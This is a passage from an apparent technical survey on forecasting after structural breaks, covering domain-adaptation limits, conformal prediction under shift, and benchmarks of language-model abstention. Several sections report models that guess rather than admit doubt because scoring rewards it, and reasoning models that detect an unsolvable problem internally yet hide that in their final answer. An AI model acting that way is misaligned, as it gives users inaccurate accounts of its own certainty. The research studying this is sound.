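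All these methods need outcomes from after the break. A merchant with a thousand voyages ahead can accept losing ten or twenty before detecting the change, but has no data to test when forecasting the first voyage after the closure. The same problem applies to any question about a single event, because the only outcome that could reveal the break is the one the forecaster is trying to predict. The merchant might watch something that changes sooner, such as the queue of ships waiting at the port, but would then have to assume that queues still relate to arrivals as they did before the closure.

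### Changes in inputs and changes in what they mean

Sometimes a forecaster has plenty of new cases but no outcomes yet. Whether these help depends on what has changed. The ships themselves may be different, or the same ships may now have different chances of arriving on time. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound that separates the two. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the outcome for a case with features *x*. If a learner fits a rule to old cases only, then with high probability

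error on new cases ≤ lowest achievable error + sampling error + 2E|*f*(old)(*X*) − *f*(new)(*X*)| + 2*d*(old inputs, new inputs),

where E is an average over old cases and *d* measures how far apart the two distributions of inputs are. The *d* term is for covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and a forecaster can investigate it by comparing old and new ships. The term before it is for posterior drift, a change in how inputs map to outcomes. It contains *f*(new), which the forecaster can't estimate from the new ships' features.

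No detector can avoid this, because if only the chances of arriving on time have changed, the new ships look the same as before. A detector that lacks their outcomes gives an alarm just as often as it would if nothing had changed. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it catches 5% of such changes, the same as if it sounded the alarm at random 5% of the time.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a guarantee against posterior drift doesn't solve the problem. The learner in the paper has labeled cases from one setting and only inputs from another, and is guaranteed that any given input has the same chance of each outcome in both.

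Their construction can be restated with ships. Suppose every past ship carried an odd number of containers and arrived late, and the new ships carry even numbers over the same range. The new ships may all be late or all be on time. The guarantee holds in both cases because no past ship carried an even number. The learner sees the same data in both cases, and whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

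Ben-David and colleagues also show that if the inputs in the two settings are far apart, the guarantee isn't enough even when a single simple rule works well in both. Close inputs and a shared rule are sufficient together, but whether a shared rule exists depends partly on the new outcomes, so the learner has to assume that one does. A common remedy, giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, is unreliable for the same reason. They describe two tasks that look identical in the training data, where reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one and raises it from almost nothing to 100% in the other.

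These worst-case results show that every learner fails in some cases, but not that such cases are common. They apply only while the learner has no outcomes from the new setting. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that guarantees require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the more modest task of noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a system can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. They count the task as learnable if, as the sample grows, the error approaches the best achievable at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

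Detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't learnable if any pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is permitted. When some inputs could come from either distribution, the best way to sort them depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. Even without overlap, the task isn't learnable for rules of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and, for each one, a single rule comes close to the best achievable error on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm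 to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the required sample size may differ from case to case, because any finite sample leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs could lie. But detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, since the system can then accept only inputs within that distance of one it has already seen. A smoothness condition on either distribution also works. They suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have such properties.

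Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show the merchant whether the on-time rate has changed. A ship of a new design is an unfamiliar input, but it may arrive on time as often as any other. And if the port's operator quietly starts to favor another company, the on-time rate falls even though every ship still looks familiar.

### What a reader of the news could add

Adams and MacKay also ran their algorithm on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and marked the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation on their chart. The algorithm used only the returns, while anyone who read a newspaper knew about the embargo within a day.

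A language model can use this kind of evidence because it can read that a canal has closed or that a law takes effect in March, and it may also read why. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that announcements, company filings and outbreak reports may change an outlook before any effect appears in a numerical series. It also cites a study of several forecasting systems in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so access to text doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

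This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which concern learners without prior knowledge. The example of odd and even containers seems silly because everyone knows that a ship's punctuality doesn't depend on whether it carries an even number of containers. A language model has learned many such facts, including that closed canals delay ships. But it learned that from accounts of earlier closures, so it should be least reliable for changes without precedent. It also has no advantage over a statistical test when nobody has written about the change.

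### A test on the US Treasury market

Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, tested whether a language model can find regime boundaries in text. They used 120 sets of minutes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, dated 2010 to 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each set alongside the previous one and classified the transition as a major pivot, an incremental change or no change. The model proposed 23 major pivots, although the prompt told it to expect at most one a year and to choose "incremental" when in doubt.

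Yi and colleagues then checked each proposed date with a version of Chow's test on 14 daily series, including Treasury yields, inflation and unemployment. The test models how the series move together in the 90 days on each side of the date, and compares a single model of the whole window with a separate model for each side. Splitting the window adds 315 parameters, and each side has only about 63 trading days, so the standard critical values don't apply. Yi and colleagues therefore simulated 500 data sets with no break and counted how often the split improved the fit as much as it did in the real data.

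They also ran the process in reverse. Four statistical detectors proposed dates from the data, and the language model judged whether the minutes on either side contained anything that could plausibly explain a break. The combined method kept the dates that passed in either direction.

To build an answer key, they asked another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to list the period's monetary policy shifts, and kept the 26 they could verify against official sources. A detection counted as a match if it fell within 90 days of an event. In the results below, precision is the share of detections that matched an event. F1 gives equal weight to precision and the share of events found, while F2 gives more weight to the share of events found.

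| Method | Events found, of 26 | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading minutes | 20 | 87% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Bai–Perron on the data | 16 | 64% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Best detector on the data alone | 17 | 71% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Best combined method | 23 | 77% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

With a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of Claude, reading the minutes gave an F1 of 0.83.

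The scores understate how accurate the language model's dates are. Windows of 90 days around the 26 events cover roughly 60% of the fifteen years, so a random date would often fall near an event, and some of the purely statistical detectors' precision may be due to chance. By contrast, 19 of the model's 23 proposed dates exactly matched the date of a listed event.

It is less clear whether the model inferred this from the minutes. Its training data very probably included histories of the period, so it could have recalled when the Fed first raised rates after the financial crisis. Yi and colleagues used a different model for the answer key to avoid grading Claude on its own answers, but both models were probably trained on the same histories. The statistical check doesn't settle the question either, because all 23 proposals passed it, including the three that matched no event.

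The study also doesn't show that the model would have given an early warning. Yi and colleagues report that it usually detected a shift on the same day, but they match shifts to the dates of the Fed's meetings, and the minutes are published three weeks later. The statistical check needs another 90 days of data. Most of the listed events are policy announcements, which the minutes naturally discuss. The model missed the "taper tantrum" of May 2013, which began with remarks by the Fed's chair between meetings. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that text can't reveal a shift that comes purely from the market.

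A stricter version would use minutes published after the model's training data ends and record the model's answer on the day they come out. It could also include periods when the committee's language changed but markets did not, to test whether the model can distinguish a regime change from a change in wording.

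## Rules for abstaining, and why their guarantees fail under shift

A forecaster with no outcomes to test its forecasts against can still decline questions that look too uncertain. In this approach, called selective prediction, the system answers when a confidence score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Some versions have a mathematical guarantee, which depends on new cases resembling old ones.

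### A threshold on confidence

The engineer C. K. Chow described the best rule of this kind in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when *p* > 1 − *c*. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the system should answer only when *p* is above 80%. The system only has to determine which side of the threshold *p* is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, because probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

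Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 ships will arrive on schedule. It is more than 90% confident about 300 ships, and 95% of those predictions are correct. It is between 80% and 90% confident about another 200, and 85% of those are correct. Its accuracy is 70% on a third group of 300 ships and 55% on the last 200. Then a canal on their route closes. The model's confidence stays the same for every kind of ship, but its accuracy in the four groups falls to 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers.

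| Answers when confidence exceeds | Coverage | Errors among answers, before | Total cost, before | Errors among answers, after | Total cost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (always) | 100% | 22.5% | 225 | 42% | 420 |
| 80% | 50% | 9% | 145 | 37% | 285 |
| 90% | 30% | 5% | 155 | 35% | 245 |

Before the closure, the 80% threshold gives the lowest total penalty, as Chow's rule implies. Afterward, the model still answers half the questions and gets 37% of those wrong. Abstaining on every question would bring a total penalty of only 200, but there is no way to tell this from the confidence scores.

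With outcomes from after the closure, the merchant could rescale the confidence scores to match accuracy again. Chow's rule would then correctly abstain on all 1,000 ships, but rescaling wouldn't help the model pick out the ships it is right about. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Before the closure, the ideal version of this model could have answered 77.5% of the questions without error. Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling does little to close the gap between real systems and the ideal because it rarely changes the order of the scores. They count distribution shift as a separate source of loss.

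*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases with unfamiliar inputs in which Chow's rule accepts everything it should reject, and others in which it rejects everything it should accept. The rule can fail this way because a classifier divides all its probability among the classes it knows. A classifier that knows only tankers and ferries might give an iceberg a 99% chance of being a tanker.

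Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured the problem in an early language model, BERT. They trained it to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an even mixture of similar questions and questions from another source. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half. When it answered only if its own probability passed a threshold, it could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct. A perfect ranking of its answers would have allowed 75%. Training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes raised the share answered from 48% to 54%. Adding some unfamiliar questions from a third source to the second model's training data raised it only slightly more, to 56%.

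### A prediction set with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered, gives a set of possible answers that widens when the model has been less accurate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe a simple version, which for voyages works like this:

1. Take a model that predicts how long voyages last, and 99 past voyages that it didn't train on.
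2. For each voyage, record how many days the prediction was off.
3. Sort these errors and find the 90th smallest. For *n* voyages and a target of 1 − α, the rank is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new voyage, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

The interval then has at least a 90% chance of containing the true duration, however bad the model is. Researchers use the word "coverage" for this chance too. The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 100 voyages is equally probable. The new voyage's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In effect, exchangeability is the assumption that the new case belongs to the same reference class as the old ones.

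With eight past voyages, step 3 requires the ninth smallest error, but there are only eight. The method treats the missing error as infinite, so the interval includes every possible duration.

The guarantee fails when voyage durations change. Suppose voyages used to average 20 days with a standard deviation of 3, and the model always predicts 20. The 90% interval runs from about 15 to 25 days. If the closure raises the average to 23 days, the same interval contains only 74% of the new durations.

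Barber and colleagues found similar losses in real data. Their 90% intervals for the flow of electricity between two Australian states contained the true value 85.2% of the time, and 89.9% of the time when they shuffled the data to remove the time order. For the 2020 US presidential election, they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote had changed in counties in the rest of the country. Those 90% intervals contained the true change only 74.3% of the time.

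They also proved a limit on how much coverage the method can lose:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ *w̃*ᵢ · *d*(*R*, *R*ⁱ).

Here *R* is the list of errors, including the new one, and *R*ⁱ is the same list with the new case and past case *i* swapped. *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The analyst can give each past case a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and *w̃*ᵢ is that weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights. If swapping cases doesn't change the distribution of the errors, the guarantee is not weakened.

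For the 20-day and 23-day voyages, with a weight of 1 on each past case, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to about 27 percentage points, and the actual fall is 16. But this calculation uses the distribution of durations after the closure, which the merchant doesn't have. Barber and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case that bears no resemblance to the old ones. They leave open whether an analyst could recognize such a case from the data.

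The weights let an analyst trust recent cases more. If each case counts for 99% as much as the next one, and a sudden change happened *k* cases ago, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ. That bound is 37 points after 100 cases, but 90 points after 10, which leaves a 90% interval with no guarantee. Discounting old cases faster doesn't solve this, because if each case counts for only 90% as much as the next, the past cases together never carry 90% of the total weight, and a 90% interval always includes every possible value.

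### Reweighting the old cases

An analyst who knows how the inputs have changed can restore the guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each old case by the frequency of its features among new cases divided by their frequency among old ones. Suppose 80% of past voyages were in summer and 20% in winter, but 20% of new voyages will be in summer and 80% in winter. Each past winter voyage then gets a weight of 4, and each past summer voyage a weight of 0.25.

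Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of airfoil noise. Without a shift, 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When they changed the mix of airfoils, coverage fell to 82.2%, and using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the merchant's 100 voyages count as only about 31. The largest ratio can matter even more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a ratio of 21 and the ratio everywhere else is about 0.99. Some standard bounds then treat the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller. The new case also gets a weight, and if that weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% interval includes every possible value. Reweighting can't handle a kind of voyage that never happened before,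 because it has no usable ratio.

The method also assumes that cases with the same features still have the same distribution of outcomes. The canal closure violates this assumption, because the same ship in the same season now takes longer. The impossibility results for learning across settings imply that no amount of data about the new ships' features can confirm the assumption.

For language models, even the ratio is hard to get, because nobody can say how common every possible prompt is. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, represent each prompt's meaning as a list of 384 numbers, then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and use its odds to estimate the ratio. They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 pairs of subjects. Without reweighting,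 every model fell well short of the 90% target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised median coverage for all 16 models.

Under a large shift, the new prompt's weight can far exceed the others combined, and the set then contains every answer. Lin and colleagues considered this valid but uninformative, so they replaced that weight with one that depends only on the old prompts. Their sets are more useful, but a set no longer includes every answer just because a question is very unlike the old ones.

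### Adjusting after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change, but they need a steady stream of outcomes. Their method keeps a working error rate, α*ₜ*, and updates it after each forecast:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where α is the target error rate and err*ₜ* is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005. With a target of 10%, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

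In the long run, the share of misses must approach 10%, whatever process generates the data. Over *T* forecasts with these settings, the share differs from 10% by at most 181/*T*. This bound is under 2 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts, but it guarantees nothing for roughly the first 200. The adjustment is slow in practice too. If the merchant keeps using the old voyages' errors after the closure, recovering well over half of the lost coverage takes about a hundred new voyages. A CUSUM chart would usually detect a shift of this size after about ten voyages.

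Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock market volatility. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, coverage stayed close to 90% with adaptive intervals during the 2008 financial crisis, while intervals with a fixed error rate failed. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over two years of trading at a time, which could hide a few weeks of poor coverage.

If the working rate falls below zero, the set includes every possible value. A rate that starts at 10% falls below zero after 23 misses in a row. Such a set is the closest formal equivalent to saying that no reference class applies, because the method no longer uses past errors to rule anything out.

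Still, the resemblance is limited. The method reaches this point only after repeated misses, so it can't help with the first voyage after the closure. It also doesn't stay there. A set that includes everything can't miss, and each hit raises the working rate until the set becomes finite again, whether or not anyone understands the new regime. Useless forecasts can also meet the long-run guarantee. A forecaster could include every duration nine times out of ten, give an absurd interval the tenth time, and have exactly 90% coverage.

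### A certified error limit for language models

Many users want one answer or none, and a limit on how often the answers they receive are wrong. Conformal sets don't provide this directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that conformal abstention limits the chance that a question leads to a wrong answer, not the error rate among the answers given. A model that answers 20% of questions, and gets half of those wrong, is wrong on only 10% of all questions.

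*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) limits the error rate among answers instead. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass and computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. It picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is below the target. If 100 answers pass, certifying a 10% limit with 90% confidence requires that at most five be wrong. Six would be too many, because a threshold with a true error rate of 10% would produce six or fewer errors about 12% of the time.

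In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a certificate survives a shift. They had two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, choose from lists of options. They trained a separate score to predict errors and used it instead of the top option's probability. The score drew on several signals, including how close the top two options were and how many options there were. They certified thresholds on familiar tasks and set a stricter fallback for unfamiliar inputs based on two practice shifts.

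Then they tested the system in nine shifted environments. Three had new subject matter, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Two changed how common each news topic was, one added requests that fitted none of the named categories, and three reordered, reworded or added to the options. With three training runs per model, this made 27 tests of each method. The results for a 10% limit were:

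| Model | Method | Answered | Errors among answers | Limit broken, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 |
| 0.6B | Certified threshold on top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| 0.6B | Conformal set with one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 |
| 4B | SHIFT-JEV | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| 4B | Certified threshold on top probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| 4B | Conformal set with one option | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

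The learned score worked much better than the model's own top probability for the smaller model, but made little difference for the larger one. The average error rates look somewhat better than they should, because an environment in which the model answers nothing counts as having no errors. Five of the 4B model's six failures came from a single training run, so one badly placed threshold can fail in most environments at once. At a stricter limit of 5%, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit, but it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and only 1.4% with the larger, a result Saeed and colleagues call vacuous.

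The bank messages show why no threshold could have done much better. The smaller model sorted only 19% of them correctly. Even if it had been more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one, it could have answered at most 21% of the messages while keeping errors to 10%. In fact, the 5% of answers it was most confident about were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, both on these messages and on a set of financial tweets.

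When Saeed and colleagues included in the score a measure of how unusual each input was, the error limits were broken more often. Total failures across three limits rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and some questions that looked familiar got confident wrong answers. Applying the stricter of the two certified thresholds to every input worked better, with three failures in 27 for the smaller model and two for the larger at the 10% limit. They found this only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

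In a tenth environment, every question had its correct option removed, so all the remaining answers were wrong. This is a small version of facing an outcome nobody has listed. SHIFT-JEV abstained on only about 40% of these questions with either model, and for the larger model the rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and they were tested on choosing from a list, not on forecasting. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors on these tasks, but the certificate would still apply only to cases like those in the calibration data. Saeed and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

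### When the shift has corrupted the confidence

Under shift, a confidence threshold is useful only to the extent that right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows this tendency weakening in a task of finding names, such as those of companies, in financial text. On familiar text, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% of sentences that the model was most confident about. With a moderate shift, abstaining on most sentences cut the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%. With a large shift, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence signal picked out a usefully large group of correct ones.

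In the moderate case, a user who knows about the shift can raise the threshold and get better answers, but needs new outcomes to know how far to raise it. In the extreme case, the only safe threshold is one that rejects everything. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly argues that if a model's ordinary error rate on the new cases is above the guaranteed limit, no adjustment made afterwards can meet that limit without heavy abstention. The user can't tell from the threshold which case applies, because the threshold uses only the confidence scores. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns that if confidence doesn't fall when the evidence gets worse, a threshold gives a false sense of security.

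Even if a model's confidence were accurate, abstaining wouldn't show that it had recognized a missing reference class. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no and abstains when its confidence is below 80%. It abstains when asked whether a fair coin will land heads, although its estimate of 50% is exactly right. But it answers a question about a ship after the canal has closed if the old record still makes it 90% confident.

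## Tests of whether models abstain and admit doubt

A confidence threshold, applied outside the model, suppresses answers whose scores fall below it. A chat model can also decline in its own words, by writing "I don't know" or pointing out what is missing. That would serve the merchant better, because the reply can include the reason no number is justified. To test how reliably models decline, researchers ask them questions that have no good answer and count how often they do so.

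### Questions that nobody should answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Each unanswerable question has one or more of six problems: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, it asks about events after the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, a necessary fact is missing, or the intent is unclear. For example, one question gives a dog's prescription as 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in math and science problems, so each problem appears both with and without the facts it needs.

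A small language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly all on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical questions. Larger models did no better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

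Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on math and science, where they often invented facts missing from the questions. Letting them reason longer made them more accurate on solvable problems but did not make them abstain more often on unsolvable ones.

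Copies of the open Tülu 3 models, published after each stage of training, suggest a cause. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from examples and from preferences between answers, then got worse when they trained on tasks with automatically checked answers.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of open models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are far behind today's best. Some of the failure seems to come from a tendency to answer rather than an inability to recognize the problem, because a prompt with a list of situations that call for abstention made models abstain more without many more false alarms. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

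### Noticing the flaw and failing to say so

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning that was missing from their final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, investigated this gap in five open reasoning models using math problems altered to be unsolvable, for instance by asking for the value of an expression with an undefined operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. On 284 such problems, the models did so between 17% and 54% of the time.

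Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. Where a model had originally reasoned until it ran out of space, it could now correctly say "I don't know" in more than half of cases. It did so less often where it had originally invented an answer. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, though the request for an explanation had already revealed that something was wrong.

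Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that the models detect when a problem is unsolvable, but the probes may partly be picking up doubts that the models have already written down. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, which fits that explanation.

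The paper's title slightly overstates the result. Liu and colleagues give a full breakdown for three models, which ran out of space about twice as often as they invented an answer. The smallest Llama model, for example, abstained on 17% of the problems, made up an answer to 28% and never finished the other 55%.

When the probe indicated an unsolvable problem, Liu and colleagues inserted a warning that information might be missing and told the model not to guess. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. These models could often recognize a flaw without reporting it, so a test that scores only final answers will underestimate how often a model recognizes one.

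### Whether the question or the model is at fault

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, which tests whether models can distinguish faulty questions from ones that are too hard for them. A user should supply the missing fact if the question is faulty and look elsewhere if it is too hard for the model, but "I don't know" doesn't tell them which to do. UA-Bench has over 3,500 questions, some requiring obscure knowledge and others difficult math. For each one, a model must give an answer, say that the question is faulty, or say that the question is beyond its ability.

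Ren and colleagues tested 18 models and calculated two F1 scores, which combine how many of the relevant cases a model labels correctly with how reliable the label is. One score covers faulty questions. The other covers sound questions that the model failed to answer correctly, where it should have admitted its own limits. Some of the results were:

| Model | Knowledge: faulty question | Knowledge: own limits | Reasoning: faulty question | Reasoning: own limits |
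|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On knowledge tasks, models were usually better at identifying faulty questions than at reporting their own limits. One question was which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Models also made the reverse mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers that left out how much either of them produced. They used algebraic symbols for the unknown amounts, then attributed their failure to find the values to their own limits.

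On reasoning tasks, the non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 for admitting its limits, while the thinking version scored 0.0. The thinking version never correctly attributed a failure to its own limits, though it was slightly more accurate, at 80.0% against 78.9%. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems teaches a model to expect a solution, so when it can't find one, it attributes the failure to the question. But thinking doesn't always lower the score. Across the five sizes of Qwen3 they tested, the thinking version scored lower on reasoning tasks every time, but higher on knowledge tasks in three cases. GPT-5 mini, which also thinks before answering, had the highest score of any model on reasoning tasks.

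A model can raise its score for admitting limits by declining questions it could have answered, because each question it declines counts as one it failed. GPT-5 mini beat Gemini 3 Flash on this measure for knowledge tasks, but it answered only 2.4% of those questions correctly, against Gemini's 32.3%. The measure can also be too harsh on a model that sensibly answers whenever it is 70% sure, because each of its wrong answers counts as a failure to know its limits.

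### Why guessing pays

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 explanation by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, who attribute this overconfidence to how models are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions will earn about 20 points if it always guesses and none if it always admits that it doesn't know. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will therefore keep the one that guesses, and reinforcement learning with the same scores will teach a model to guess.

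More generally, suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one loses *b*, and "I don't know" earns *d*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering pays when *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* > *d*, or

*p* > (*b* + *d*) / (*a* + *b*).

Under ordinary grading, wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, so a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure, which is Chow's rule expressed in rewards.

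Zong and colleagues tried putting such payoffs in the prompt, without any further training. They asked questions about obscure facts and, whenever a model abstained, made it guess afterwards. This showed whether the model had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. They also tried some extreme payoffs with GPT-5 mini. In the table below, the fourth column applies the formula above:

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
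|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Increasing the penalty for errors a hundredfold made practically no difference, although it should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was almost certain. Raising the reward for abstaining had much more effect. But the model still gave 68% of the right answers it had when "I don't know" earned 40 points, a reward at which a model maximizing its score would never have answered. It seems to treat the payoffs as a hint about how cautious to be rather than calculating with them.

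They can still help as hints. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. The full version of the method also asks the model to state its confidence and reminds it of principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Selecting the same number of answers by highest stated confidence gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%, though the full method beat this approach for the two other models in the main comparison. Only giving permission to say "I don't know" had unpredictable effects. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and a small Llama model answered almost none.

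### Training models to stop

If guessing comes from the rewards used in training, changing those rewards should reduce it. Ren and colleagues tried this with 5,000 examples made from math problems. They left some problems unchanged, made some too hard for the model and removed necessary conditions from others. The model gained 1 point for a right answer or a correct label, got 0 for admitting inability when that was not the expected label, and lost 1 point for anything else. On an unchanged problem, answering therefore has a higher expected score than admitting inability when the chance of being right is above 50%.

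The training raised a small Qwen model's score for admitting its limits from 23.3 to 53.5 on reasoning tasks and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge tasks, without making it less accurate. The score on knowledge tasks rose even though all the training problems were mathematical. Ren and colleagues also trained a copy of the model only on answerable problems, using an ordinary reward. That copy's score for spotting faulty questions in reasoning tasks fell from 68.6 to 21.4, which supports the idea that rewarding only right answers weakens abstention.

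Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a model 1 point for success, *c* for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. In principle, the model should then try only when its chance of success is above *c*, but standard reinforcement learning often produced a model that always fell back. Success is rare early in training, so falling back scores higher. Once the model almost always falls back, it makes too few attempts to learn that trying could score higher, and the training signal fades.

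Their remedy was to maximize a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)).

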